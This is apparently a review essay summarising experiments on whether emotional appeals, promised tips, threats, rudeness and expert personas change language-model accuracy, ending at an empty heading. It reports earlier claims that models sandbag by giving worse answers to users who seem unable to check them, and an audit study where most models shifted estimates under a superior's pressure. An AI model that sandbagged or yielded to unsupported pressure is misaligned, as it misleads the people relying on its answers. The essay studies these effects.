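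Accuracy rose by about 1%, with a p-value of .74. If the phrases had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 74% of the time. The result is close to the 0.94 points in the original data. The two experiments found similar effects for an average emotional phrase, and differ only in whether the average or the best phrase is treated as the main result.

The replication covered four other techniques as well.

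| Technique | What the researchers added | Average change in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 0% | .80 |
| Expert persona | A role suited to the task | +1% | .21 |
| Sandbagging, educated user | A biography of a very educated user | −1% | .20 |
| Sandbagging, uneducated user | A biography of a very uneducated user | −1% | .27 |
| Re-reading | The task a second time | Clear gain for the two Llama 3 models only | below .05 for each of them |

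Sandbagging here means giving worse answers to users who seem unable to check them. Earlier researchers had reported that models did this, but in the replication the uneducated user got answers as good as the educated user's. Chain-of-thought prompting probably had no measurable effect because newer models often reason step by step without being asked. When the prompt asked for steps, GPT-4o's replies grew from 531 to 931 characters, but its accuracy stayed the same.

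Re-reading serves as a positive control. It improved both Llama 3 models on these same questions, so they had room to improve, but the emotional phrases did not detectably help them. Re-reading did not clearly help the other four models, so a ceiling effect remains possible for them, especially on the one benchmark where accuracy was nearly perfect.

### Happy, frightened and disgusted users

Li and colleagues' phrases mostly encourage the model. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead added sentences in which the user expresses a feeling but asks for nothing extra. Before a multiple-choice question about saving for a holiday, for example, the user might write "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" or "Ugh, this whole scenario is just grossing me out already." GPT-4o wrote the sentences to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or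 surprise. The researchers tested them on Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, using six benchmarks covering school mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and a mix of hard reasoning problems.

For most combinations of model, task and emotion, accuracy stayed close to the baseline. It varied most on SocialIQA, whose questions are about people's intentions and reactions in everyday situations, but no emotion consistently helped there, and one that raised accuracy for one model could lower it for another. A sentence about feelings plausibly matters more when the question is also about feelings, because the model may treat the sentence as part of the situation in the question. It could do this without any concern for the user.

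Zhao and colleagues added emotional sentences of varying strength to medical exam questions, such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Stronger wording changed the scores only slightly and in no consistent direction. They also asked four graduate students to write emotional sentences for 250 of the medical questions, 219 of which they could score. Qwen3-14B did about equally well with the students' sentences and GPT-4o's, so the weak results do not seem to come from GPT-4o expressing emotion unnaturally.

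On the school mathematics problems, they also tested a fourth model, GPT-OSS, and compared putting an emotional sentence before the problem with rewording the problem. The added sentence changed accuracy by less than half a point in three models and by at most 1.8 points in GPT-OSS. Rewording had a larger effect overall, lowering accuracy by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. All four models did worst on the problems reworded to express surprise, which suggests that the rewording made some of those problems harder to understand.

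### What picking an emotion for each question achieves

The small averages could hide larger effects that cancel out, if fear helps on some questions and happiness on others. Zhao and colleagues built a system called EmotionRL to exploit this. It works as follows:

1. For every training question, the language model answers six times, once with each emotion. The system records a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
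2. A separate program turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A small neural network learns to predict from these numbers which emotions lead to right answers.
4. For a new question, the network picks one emotion, and the language model answers once.

In the third step, each emotion's target weight is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all six emotions. If two emotions led to right answers and four to wrong ones, the first two get a weight of 0.29 each and the other four get 0.11 each. If all six answers were right or all six were wrong, every emotion gets 1/6, and the network learns no preference from that question. The models already got about 95% of the school mathematics problems right, so most of those problems must have been uninformative in this way.

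On five benchmarks, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often somewhat better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that emotional framing carries a weak signal that a system can use if it adapts the framing to the question. The gain is some evidence that the differences between the six prompts are not pure noise, because a network cannot learn to predict noise on new questions.

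The gain is much weaker evidence that emotion is responsible. Any six wordings will produce right answers on somewhat different questions. The obvious control would use six neutral sentences, such as "Here is the next question" and "Consider the following", and train the same network to choose among them. If that produced the same gain, EmotionRL would be a method for choosing among varied prompts, and emotions would be one way to vary them. Zhao and colleagues compared their system only with the plain question and the average fixed emotion.

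That second comparison is easy to beat. A network that always picked the emotion with the best training score, whatever the question, would probably beat the average of all six. GPT-4o also read each question before writing the emotional sentences, so they could contain information about it. For one medical exam question, it wrote that the user was thrilled to tackle "this ethical dilemma", which indicates the type of question. A neutral sentence that mentioned an ethical dilemma might have helped just as much.

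### Polite and rude requests

Rudeness offers a related test, because a person who responds to encouragement usually responds to insults too. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote requests at eight levels of politeness and had native speakers rank them. For English they used 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 got 60.0% right with the politest wording and 51.9% with the rudest. GPT-4's scores ranged from 73.9% to 79.1% with no clear trend across the politeness levels. It got 75.8% with the politest wording and 76.5% with the rudest.

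The largest drop was in the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which scored 55.1% at the politest level, 51.3% at the second-rudest and 28.4% at the rudest, where guessing would give 25%. The same model before post-training fell only from 54.7% to 51.2%, so post-training produced most of the sensitivity to insults. One possible explanation is that the chat model plays a human character, who might take offence and stop cooperating. Another is that developers train chat models to turn down abusive messages. In another of Yin and colleagues' tasks, this model often refused to answer the rudest prompts. If it did the same here, the low score reflects refusals more than worse reasoning.

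The pattern changed with the language. On 5,591 questions in Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best with the second-rudest wording. On a Chinese exam, GPT-4 scored lowest with the politest wording.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that rudeness helped. GPT-4o's accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite requests to 84.8% with very rude ones such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The study used only 50 questions, so the four-point difference amounts to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran each version ten times and calculated statistical significance across the ten runs. Repeating the same 50 questions gives a more precise average for those questions, but no better estimate of accuracy on others. Even the rudest prompts began with a standard instruction that included the word "Please".

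The steady rise did not last. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also titled *Mind Your Tone*, describe a repetition in February 2026 with a set of 50 questions, again on GPT-4o. It scored 82.2% with very polite requests, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones. They then put 570 MMLU questions to four inexpensive models and added two more extreme tones, gushing flattery and threats of destruction. These are the average accuracies for five of the seven tones:

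| Model | Flattery | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-5-nano also shows a clear ceiling effect. It got more than 99% of the 50 questions right in every tone, and rudeness seemed to make no difference. On the harder 570, threats lowered its accuracy by 11 points. Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that tone affects how much hidden reasoning a model does, or diverts some of it to safety checks, but they call this speculative.

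*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects. It compared very polite, neutral and very rude versions of 1,446 questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The very rude versions began with the "poor creature" sentence that had seemed to help GPT-4o. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 3. Rude prompts did worse than neutral or polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, usually by a point or two, so rudeness may make answers slightly worse in general.

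*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-4o's average scores over ten runs on 570 questions. The model scored 88.6% with flattery and 89.0% with rudeness. That difference is smaller than the variation between the runs with rudeness, which ranged from 88.1% to 89.8%.

Politeness seems to matter more when researchers rate the whole reply. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 replies from five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts raised the average quality rating by up to 11%. Courteous or direct requests worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. The rating combined eight qualities, including clarity, depth and the absence of toxic language. A model that matched the tone of a rude prompt would lose points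 even if its answer were just as accurate, so these ratings can't be compared directly with the share of right answers.

### More emotion, more tasks

If an emotional appeal gives a model a motive, a stronger appeal should work at least as well as a weaker one until the model is doing its best. The evidence doesn't show that the strength of the appeal matters in this way. On the medical questions, "extremely afraid" did about as well as "afraid". Li and colleagues tried 15 combinations of two or three of their phrases with ChatGPT. On six of their seven tasks, no combination beat the best single phrase, although they concluded that more phrases generally work better.

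This is an imperfect test of whether stronger appeals have larger effects, because "I am extremely surprised" expresses more emotion than "I am surprised" but gives the model no more reason to try hard. A better experiment would raise the stakes in steps, such as from a school quiz to a job interview to a medical emergency, and check separately whether the model finds each claim believable. Li and colleagues' career sentence is closer to an appeal based on stakes than anything in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and the Wharton researchers later tested it alongside tips and threats.

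A motive that works on one task should also work on others. The career sentence was the best of the eleven phrases on Instruction Induction but did poorly on BIG-Bench. BIG-Bench was harder and left far more room for improvement, so a ceiling effect does not explain the poor result there.

These failures count most against the idea that the model portrays a human character with ordinary human reactions. Nobody predicted that a threat would help Gemini 2.5 Flash but hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model from the same family. To explain the difference, one would have to assign each character a temperament after seeing the scores, so that one tries harder when threatened and the other panics. Learned association fits these irregular results better, though it would fit almost any irregular result.

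The results fit the hypothesis of a helpful assistant better, since it predicted only a small gain, and only where the model could do extra checking. Several of these experiments left little room for checking. Dobariya and Kumar and Cai and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter and not to explain, so a model without hidden reasoning could not write out any extra steps. But when Zhou and Ackerman stressed the importance of a writing competition, the models had room to write more, and judges usually preferred the result.

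## Do promised tips and threats improve the answers?

Promised tips and threats have rarely made language models more accurate in experiments that scored answers against an answer key. Much of the evidence that they help comes from experiments that measured something else, such as reply length.

### Longer answers

In Vogel's informal test, ChatGPT's replies were 11% longer than average when the prompt offered a $200 tip, 6% longer when it offered $20 and 2% shorter when it refused a tip, according to Mauran. The replies got longer as the sum rose, as they might if ChatGPT wanted money. But the sentence refusing a tip also left out the words "for a perfect solution", so asking for perfection may explain some of the difference. Only the $20 and $200 prompts differed in the sum alone, and Vogel compared them using a single request.

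Vogel explained the result from the design stance. Offers of money probably go with longer answers on bitcoin forums, Vogel told Mauran, so a model would probably learn the connection in pre-training. Vogel was surprised that post-training had not erased it.

When Mauran asked ChatGPT for the best films of 2023, it gave one top-ten list when no tip was promised and two lists when a tip was promised. A second list may be useful, but it doesn't make the first more accurate.

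Within weeks the tip appeared in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023), which recommended 26 principles for improving prompts. The sixth is to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" and the tenth is to include the phrase "You will be penalized". For each principle, the researchers chose 20 questions, had each model answer once with the principle and once without, and asked people to compare the answers. They reported that GPT-4's answers improved by an average of 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy across the principles.

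Those averages cover everything from worked examples to penalties, so they are weak evidence about the effect of offering money. The example prompt that offers a tip also asks for a simple explanation, and either change could have improved the answer. The quality score is also hard to interpret. Bsharat and colleagues define it as a percentage increase in quality, but they also remark that one principle improved every question, which suggests that the score is the share of questions on which raters preferred the new answer. If so, and if raters had to pick a winner, a useless phrase would score about 50%, which was roughly the average across models. But a useless phrase would score lower if raters could declare a tie, so the average doesn't show that the principles did nothing.

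Bsharat and colleagues' accuracy score also depended on human judgment. In one example, GPT-4 first called the advice "If you have work, just start working" helpful, then called it unhelpful after seeing a few examples of good and bad advice. The researchers counted this change as a correction.

### What happens as the tip grows

Salinas and Morstatter used tasks with known answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is sarcastic, or what number solves a school arithmetic problem. In December 2023 they put 11,000 questions from 11 tasks to GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, all now very old models. They added either a refusal to tip or an offer of $1 to $1,000 "for a perfect response". These are the shares of right answers:

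| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

GPT-3.5 did best with no added sentence, although all its scores were within 0.6 points of each other. The two larger Llama models got worse with every increase in the tip. With 11,000 questions, the sampling error of each score is about half a point, so a fall of more than five points between the $1 and $1,000 tips is very unlikely to be due to chance.

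The $1,000 offer lowered the 70B model's score by eight points compared with making no offer. Even if these models want money and found the larger offers harder to believe, that would explain only why $1,000 worked no better than $1. It would not explain the drop, since an agent can ignore an offer it doesn't believe.

The smallest model looks more like a worker who wants a tip. Its score rose by 10.8 points when Salinas and Morstatter offered $10 and fell by 6.5 points when they refused to pay. But it also rose by 7.6 points when they offered nothing and only turned the question into a command, for example "Select the best label" instead of "Which label is best?" They suggest that small models rely more on incidental features of the wording, and this model's results fit that explanation well.

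They also compared which questions were answered correctly under each wording. The larger the tip they offered GPT-3.5, the more its pattern of right and wrong answers differed from its pattern after "I won't tip". The size of the tip seems to have affected the output systematically, even though accuracy hardly changed. A desire for money should also have improved accuracy. Learned association could produce the systematic change without improving accuracy if large sums appear in different kinds of text from small ones, perhaps more often in jokes and scams.

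### The Wharton experiment

The most thorough test of both tips and threats is the Wharton report of August 2025. Meincke and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Only o4-mini is a reasoning model, and all five are well behind the models of late 2026. They used the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing would get about 10% right.

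They compared a baseline prompt with eight variants. Two offered money, such as "I'll tip you a trillion dollars if you answer this question correctly." Three were short threats to punch the model, report it to HR or harm an animal ("If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!"). The others were the career sentence, the email about shutting the model down and the adapted Windsurf prompt about a mother with cancer. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

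Eight variants on five models make 40 comparisons with a baseline on each benchmark. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If none of the phrases had any effect, we would still expect

40 × 0.05 = 2

significant differences on each benchmark. Meincke and colleagues found five on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce five or more about 5% of the time, and ten or more about once in 50,000 experiments.

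The comparisons are not fully independent, because all eight variants for a model share one baseline. If the baseline happened to come out low, every phrase would look helpful. The significant results do in fact cluster by model:

| Models | Comparisons on both benchmarks | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini | 48 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 1.6 | 14 |

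The three OpenAI models show no sign of responding to any of the phrases. The two Gemini models probably responded to some of them, though a shared baseline may account for part of the cluster.

A stricter threshold guards against chance findings. Dividing 5% by the 40 comparisons on a benchmark gives 0.00125, which keeps the probability of even one false positive on that benchmark at 5% or less. On GPQA, the career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by four points with a p-value of 0.002, which is significant on its own but narrowly misses the stricter threshold.

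### The email and the cancer prompt

The shutdown email clearly made the answers worse. It produced Gemini 1.5 Flash's only significant difference on GPQA and sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro. Meincke and colleagues read the replies and found that the models had often discussed the email instead of answering the question.

A model that wanted to avoid being shut down would have had good reason to answer the question. But the email asks its recipient to submit the question to a language model, and a model that takes itself to be the recipient may reasonably reply to the email instead. This explains the drop in accuracy more simply than supposing that the model panicked. The drop therefore reflects confusion about the task and is weak evidence of how well the model reasons under threat.

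The cancer prompt produced the only large gain, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by close to 10 percentage points. There was no comparable gain for the other four models, or for the same model on the science questions in GPQA. If the model had wanted to save the imaginary mother, it should have had the same reason to work hard on GPQA.

The prompt also combines this motive with an expert role and a strong hint to check the answer, since the predecessor in the story was killed for "not validating their work themselves". If a version without the mother, the killing and the billion dollars produced the same gain, the motive would have been unnecessary.

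Whatever its cause, the gain is an accidental positive control, because it shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash had room to improve on the engineering questions. None of the two tips or the short threats came close to a gain of 10 points. A ceiling effect cannot explain that shortfall for this model and benchmark.

The other models had no such control, so their null results are weaker evidence against a desire for money. The experiment was still precise enough to detect a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the career sentence on GPQA extended about 2.5 points either side of the estimate, so a five-point gain from a tip would probably have been detectable.

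### A thousand dollars or a trillion

Neither a $1,000 tip nor a trillion-dollar tip produced a meaningful overall improvement. These two sums are a poor test of whether the size of a tip matters, because almost nobody could pay a trillion dollars. An agent that wants money might sensibly ignore that offer, as it might the billion in the Windsurf prompt, and still work for the thousand.

The $1,000 offer is the more informative of the two because a person could conceivably pay it. Salinas and Morstatter offered smaller sums, which are a better test of whether the size of the tip matters, but they tested older models. Neither experiment found that accuracy rises steadily with the reward.

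Meincke and colleagues' result for threats is directly relevant to Sergey Brin's remark, which they cite. Their threat to punch the model is close to what he described, and two of the models they tested came from Google. Brin was speaking about the past, so threats may have helped some earlier model. But threats of destruction did not help consistently in Dobariya and Kumar's later test either.

Meincke and colleagues also found large changes in both directions on individual questions, which mostly cancelled out in the averages.

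### A study that found threats helpful

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) reported improvements of up to 1,336% when prompts included threats. The study used 3,390 replies from versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task, including policy analysis, medical ethics, programming and translation.

The 1,336% figure refers to formal language in Claude's policy analyses. Samancioglu's eleven measures include the number of characters and words, the length of sentences, and the frequency of words that suggest analysis or certainty. One measure compares the reply with reference texts from the same field. None measures whether the answer is right, so the study can show that a phrase makes a reply longer or more formal, but not that it makes the reply more accurate.

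The phrases are also unlike the threats in popular advice. They include claims that the decision has serious consequences, that people will suffer if the analysis is inadequate, and that senior leaders and regulators require it. The phrase with the largest effect tells the model that it is a senior expert whose "professional reputation depends on the quality of this analysis". The expert persona alone, without the personal stake, could make the language more formal.

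A programming example shows why longer replies need a separate check. When asked for a Python function to sort a list of whole numbers, the model wrote two lines that used Python's built-in sorting command. Samancioglu then told the model that it was a senior engineer on "mission-critical systems" and that there could be serious consequences if the code failed. The reply grew from 89 characters to 1,247, which Samancioglu counts as an improvement of about 1,300%.

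The new version uses the same sorting command, surrounded by checks on the input and the result. Some of the checks may be worth having in critical software. But the added phrase described the code as being for critical software, so even a programmer with no fear of consequences would have written something more elaborate. The additions also introduced a mistake. According to its description, the function returns an empty list after an error, but the code stops and reports the error.

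Samancioglu acknowledges that the design does not show the threat itself caused the improvements, and that the complexity of the prompts may have. The study also found harmful effects in about a third of conditions, more often than it found improvements. Its results are compatible with the null results from Wharton, because a phrase can make an essay longer without helping a model choose the right answer to a physics question.

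### Paying the models of 2026

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a promised payment on 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for money, such as adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a table, solving a small sudoku and copying distorted text. These tasks suit the question because researchers designed them so that effort would affect the result.

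Each model attempted every task 20 times under each of five prompts, which gives 3,680 answers per prompt:

| Prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 68.5% |
| States that there is no payment | 68.1% |
| Promises $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Casts the model as a human participant, without payment | 68.6% |
| Casts the model as a human participant, with the same payment | 68.6% |

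Comparing the last two rows is especially useful for testing whether the model portrays a human character. A human participant in a paid experiment presumably has a use for money even if the model doesn't, but the payment made no difference to that character's score either. A defender of the human-character hypothesis could reply that the character was conscientious, since every prompt also asked for the most accurate answers possible.

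Belotti and colleagues estimate that promising payment, compared with saying there would be none, raised the log-odds of a right answer, log(p / (1 − p)) where p is the probability of getting it right, by 0.045, with a standard error of 0.070. The 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.18. On a task that a model gets right half the time, that means anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 4.5. The data rule out a large average benefit, but not a small one. Some of the printed p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the estimates and standard errors are a safer guide.

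On several tasks, the models had little room to improve. With neutral instructions, they got 100% of the additions right and scored at least 90% on three other tasks. They had far more room on sudoku (25%), counting zeros (27%) and copying strings of special characters (37%), but they may have lacked the necessary ability, for example because they misread the image. The experiment had no positive control to show that a different instruction could make the same model do better.

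The experiment also limited how long a model could reason, which is the most obvious way for it to try harder. Belotti and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, including any hidden reasoning, and counted longer answers as wrong. Models with adjustable reasoning were already set to high effort and could use up to 80% of that allowance, or about 1,640 tokens, for reasoning. A model that responded to the promise of money by reasoning longer about a sudoku might have run out of tokens and had its answer marked wrong.

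Belotti and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that language models have no effort to adjust because their architecture fixes the computation for each query. The architecture does roughly fix the computation for each token, but a model can write more or fewer tokens before it answers, and the reasoning setting in their experiment is meant to influence how many. Comparing the length of the hidden reasoning with and without the bonus would test directly whether the offer made the models put in more effort.

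They also propose a practical use for the null result. Economists who run online experiments worry that participants will let a chatbot do the work. If people respond to payment and language models don't, performance that stays the same with and without payment could help reveal that participants used a chatbot.

### When a reward looks like a bribe

A reward can also work against the person who offers it. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave models the role of a senior associate at an audit firm. The twelve settings included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, some at more than one level of reasoning. Each model estimated a figure in a fictional company's accounts, such as how much to set aside for customers who will not pay. It then received a message that a superior or the client's chief financial officer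 considered the estimate too high or too low. The message asked the model to reconsider but gave no new evidence.

In some versions, the superior added that promotions were coming and "your name is the front runner". The financial officer instead said that the company would soon be hiring and was impressed with the model's work. To rule out an effect from the extra words alone, Wang also wrote versions with an irrelevant remark of similar length, such as that a meeting had moved to Thursday.

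The superior's plain disagreement significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings, so most of the models responded to pressure. Adding the prospect of a promotion or a job made them revise their estimates less. They also described the offer as a threat to their independence, although their role instructions never mentioned independence.

We would expect the opposite from an agent that simply wants the promotion. But a principled auditor might react as the model did, so this doesn't rule out a human character. Wang notes that the evidence on people is mixed, and that in one earlier study, career concerns made human auditors more cautious about important clients.

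The result does show that these models responded to what the offer meant in context. Offering a few cents for a correct sum gives no reason to doubt the request, but a promotion mentioned alongside pressure to change an audit looks like a bribe. Learned association could also explain this, since text about auditing often treats such offers as a conflict of interest. But the association would have to involve the whole situation, because a simple link between rewards and greater compliance would predict the wrong result.

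Wang measured how far the estimates moved in cases that have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward could make these models more accurate. An experimenter could test that by giving the models accounts with a known error and promising the promotion for finding it.

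## Does telling the model that it is an expert help?

Telling a language model that it is an expert tends to make its answers to open-ended questions more detailed and technical. It has rarely made factual answers more accurate, and it can make the model worse at following the other instructions in a prompt.

If we apply the intentional stance carefully, we should expect both the extra detail and the lack of any gain in accuracy. The sentence "You are a cardiologist" suggests what kind of answer the user wants, but it gives the model no knowledge or motive. A cardiologist who is asked about salt at a dinner party will probably answer in two sentences. If a colleague asks for her professional opinion, she will probably say far more, though she knows the same facts both times. An expert persona should therefore change the depth and style of a reply when the model can choose them, but make little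 difference when it only has to pick the right option out of four. Praise such as "world-class" complicates the test because it also signals how good the work should be.

### Factual questions

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested whether mentioning a role in the prompt makes a model's answers more accurate. For the 2024 revision of the paper, they gave 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to nine models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, all now far behind the frontier. They tried 162 roles, including 112 occupations. Most of the others were relationships, such as mother or friend. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the person the model was addressing ("You are talking to a fireman").

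No role produced significantly better answers than leaving the role out. Most made no clear difference, and some lowered accuracy. A role from the same field as the question did better than one from another field, but only by 0.4 percentage points, or one extra right answer in 250 questions. Zheng and colleagues could detect such a small difference because they collected more than 1.5 million answers per model across their roles and wordings.

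Always using the best role for each question would have raised accuracy significantly, but nobody can identify that role without first seeing the answers. With 162 roles to try, a model that wavers between two options has 162 chances to pick the right one. To test whether the best role could be chosen in advance, the researchers trained a small program to identify a question's subject, which it did correctly 78% of the time, and used the role that had worked best for that subject. They also trained a program to predict the best role directly. Most of their methods did barely better than choosing a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. If a physicist persona directed a model to its knowledge of physics, it should predictably improve the model's answers to physics questions.

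Vaugrante and colleagues' replication also found no clear gain from a role suited to the task. A 2025 Wharton report by Basil, Mollick and colleagues is subtitled *Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy*. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the Wharton report among several studies that found personas had small and unpredictable effects on benchmark scores.

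### Names and favourite colours

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) set out three requirements for personas: an expert persona should never make answers worse, irrelevant details should not affect them, and a persona with more education or more relevant expertise should do at least as well as one with less. The researchers tested nine Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in general knowledge, logic and mathematics.

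Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. On average, fixed labels such as "an expert in biology" brought no significant gain, while experts tailored to each question brought a small but significant one. Gemma 2 27B generated the tailored personas from the questions, for example specifying an expert in Minoan civilization rather than just in history.

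The tailored labels may have worked as hints. "Expert in properties of the ceiling function" identifies the main concept in a mathematics problem for a small model, regardless of the role it assigns. Testing a prompt that names the topic without assigning a role would show whether the role itself helps.

Irrelevant details had larger effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours. These sentences changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points.

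That figure comes from the worst name or colour in its group, so it exaggerates the typical effect, just as picking the best of the eleven emotional phrases exaggerated their gain. But luck would account for only about six points even on the smallest task, which had 200 logic puzzles, and the average loss was also significant in a regression that included all the irrelevant personas.

Treating a model as an agent with beliefs and desires gives no sensible reason to expect it to do worse at algebra after being told that its name is Gustavo. Some of the measured drop may be due to formatting, since a program searched each reply for text that looked like a final answer and could have missed one in an unusual format. The researchers also told the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of their work. This made the two largest models more robust but did not help the smaller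 ones overall.

The results for education fit the prediction much better. The researchers described the model as uneducated or as having an education level from primary school to graduate school. Each step up this scale raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. For the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with education level in the expected order on more than half of the tasks. A model can hold back knowledge to portray someone uneducated, but portraying a professor does not give it knowledge it lacks.

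### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

An expert persona might help with some tasks and harm others, and an average over all tasks could hide both effects. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, suggest that the effect depends on the stage of training in which the model learned the ability a task requires. Models learn most of their facts in pre-training, and learn tone, format and when to refuse in post-training. Because a persona is a kind of instruction, Hu and colleagues expect it to strengthen what the model learned in post-training and to interfere with recalling facts.

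The test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. Most of the models tested were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change in score when the model received a description of an expert in the matching field.

| Category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
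| Role play | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Mathematics | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Extracting information | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| Science and technology | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |

Hu and colleagues report gains in five of the eight categories, which matches the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 8B improved in four categories and Mistral 7B in none. Each category has only ten requests, so changes of a tenth of a point mean very little. Scores for mathematics, coding and the humanities fell in all three models, as the researchers' explanation requires. Reasoning fits it less well, because they list reasoning among the abilities that come from pre-training but attribute the higher reasoning scores to better formatting, which comes from post-training. Their explanation is hard to refute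 if they can decide which stage a task depends on after seeing the scores.

In one of their examples, describing the model as an expert didn't help. They asked Mistral 7B for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it claimed that nine of the possible rolls add up to less than 3, when only one does. The full version of this persona describes accuracy as "your highest value" and includes an instruction to double-check every arithmetic operation.

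Expert personas seem to reduce accuracy on factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal persona such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. However, the models wrote no answers in this test. A program compared the probabilities they gave to the letters A, B, C and D.

The scores for individual models make it doubtful that telling them they were experts caused the loss. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B did exactly as well with an expert persona as without one on science and on the humanities. Its whole loss came from the social sciences and a miscellaneous group. The researchers had no matching expert for either and used a description of a "genuinely helpful assistant" instead. With that description, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social sciences, which is worse than guessing. The description is unlikely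 to have removed the model's knowledge of the subject and probably disrupted how it chose among the answer letters.

Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, a system that uses a persona's style only where it helps. The model writes its own practice questions, answers each with and without a persona, and compares the two answers twice, once in each order. It learns from the persona's answer only if that answer wins both times. The researchers also train a small switch to recognise the questions where the persona's answer wins. For Qwen2.5-7B, the switch turned the learned style on for about 6% of MMLU questions but for 73% to 78% of harmful requests, which a safety-monitor persona had made the model refuse more often. So the kind of task partly indicates whether a persona will help, even though Zheng and colleagues could not predict which persona would help with a given factual question.

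### Depth against clarity

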